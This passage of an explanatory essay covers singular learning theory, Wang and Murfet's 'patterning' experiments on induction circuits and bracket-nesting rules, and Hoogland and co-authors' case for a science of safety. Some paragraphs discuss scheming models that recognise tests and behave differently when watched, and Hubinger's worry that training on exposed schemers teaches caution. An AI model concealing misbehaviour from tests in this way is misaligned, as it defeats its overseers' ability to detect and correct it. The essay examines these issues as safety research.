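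### Choosing an algorithm through the data

Wang and Murfet use the theory to influence what a network learns. They call this patterning, and describe it as the reverse of interpretability, in which researchers start from a trained network and try to work out how it functions. Their method for choosing between two algorithms relies on three assumptions:

- the algorithms fit the training data equally well but have different LLCs;
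- we can change those LLCs in a predictable way by changing the data;
- gradient descent more often reaches the algorithm with the lower LLC.

To decide which training examples to emphasize, the researchers estimate how much each example affects the LLC of each algorithm. They call this effect a susceptibility and measure it by sampling network weights around those of trained networks. They then emphasize the examples that raise the LLC of the unwanted algorithm more than that of the wanted one.

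A first experiment tested whether susceptibilities could guide changes to a known circuit, the induction circuit, which helps a language model continue a repeated phrase. For example, after "the cat … the", the model predicts "cat". Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the pieces of text most closely connected with this circuit. They then trained four small transformers, each with about three million parameters, for each of four weightings.

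The circuit almost entirely failed to form when they gave those pieces of text no weight, and it formed earlier when they doubled or quadrupled the weight. Networks with the normal weighting usually had one induction head, the component that does the copying, while those with the quadruple weighting often had three. The measurements clearly picked out relevant text, but we would expect a network to learn less about repetition without the examples that reward it.

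The second experiment is closer to the problem of alignment. The network has to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, like (())(). As in an earlier study by Li and colleagues, the training data leave out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A rule that checks the nesting and a rule that only counts the brackets then both fit the data perfectly. On the omitted strings, a network scores 1 if it checks the nesting and 0 if it only counts the brackets.

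Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks and found two informative kinds of string:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two additional closing brackets at the end. Adding them should raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. Adding them should raise the LLC of the counting rule.

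Both rules reject all these strings, so the new examples don't directly show the network which rule to use. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned the counting rule. With more "almost equal" strings, the nesting rule became more common.

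LLC estimates for 15 of the original networks only partly matched the plan. As intended, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of networks that checked nesting and hardly changed it for those that counted. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered it for both rules, and more so for nesting. Training still moved in the intended direction, since the gap between the LLCs had shifted in favour of nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method is accurate only for small changes to the data, and that these changes were too large.

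This is some of the best evidence that differences in λ affect what gradient descent learns, because the outcome changed when the researchers changed the LLCs. But the new strings also changed the gradients. An "almost nested" string looks correct until its last two brackets, so it may push a network towards comparing the totals. In many "almost equal" strings, closing brackets outnumber opening ones early on, which may push the network towards checking the order. Either effect could change which rule the network learns even if λ had no influence. Wang and Murfet treat the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis.

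The method would also have to be much more reliable for use in alignment, because a developer who wanted to avoid a dangerous algorithm could not accept a method that still often produced it. The method succeeded almost completely in producing the counting rule, which gives the wrong answer on every omitted string. When it was used to produce the nesting rule, it raised the average score only to about one half.

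It also requires examples of both algorithms, because Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in networks that had already learned one rule or the other. They could tell which rule each network had learned by testing it on the omitted strings. But anyone who has such strings could add them to the training data with the correct labels. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay gave the example of a model trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a few per cent of training games fixed this.

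Patterning would be most useful where developers can't create the cases that separate the two solutions, as with a schemer that recognises tests. But they would also find it hard to obtain a known schemer to measure. Hubinger expects that fake opportunities to misbehave would expose some early schemers, though he fears that training on those cases would mainly teach a model to be more cautious. The exposed schemers might still provide the measurements patterning needs, if later schemers worked in a similar way.

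### A science of safety

Hoogland and his co-authors make a broader case for the theory in *You Are What You Eat*. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a product with known properties. AI developers can predict a model's average loss fairly well, but not which abilities or habits it will have. The paper calls for progress on what it describes as learning to read a model's structure (interpretability) and learning to write it (patterning).

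They use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. Engineers built early engines without a theory of heat. As pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and engineers needed thermodynamics to make the engines safe. More powerful AI systems may likewise push the world into conditions unlike those in their training data, where past experience is a poor guide.

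Others object that we may never understand networks well enough for safety. Hoogland and his co-authors accept that this may be true, but they think recent discoveries of readable structure in language models make the attempt worthwhile.

This case needs measurements that reveal how a model works before its behaviour causes harm, and a way of using them to change what the model learns. It does not depend on networks preferring simple algorithms. The bracket experiment gives the case some support. The history of steam engines supports having some theory of how networks learn, but doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one.

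Another limitation is that the LLC depends on how the loss changes on a chosen set of data. If part of a network affects its answers only on inputs outside that set, changing that part doesn't affect the loss, so the LLC can't be used to learn what the part does. Researchers could measure the loss on other inputs, but they would first have to guess which inputs trigger the dangerous behaviour.
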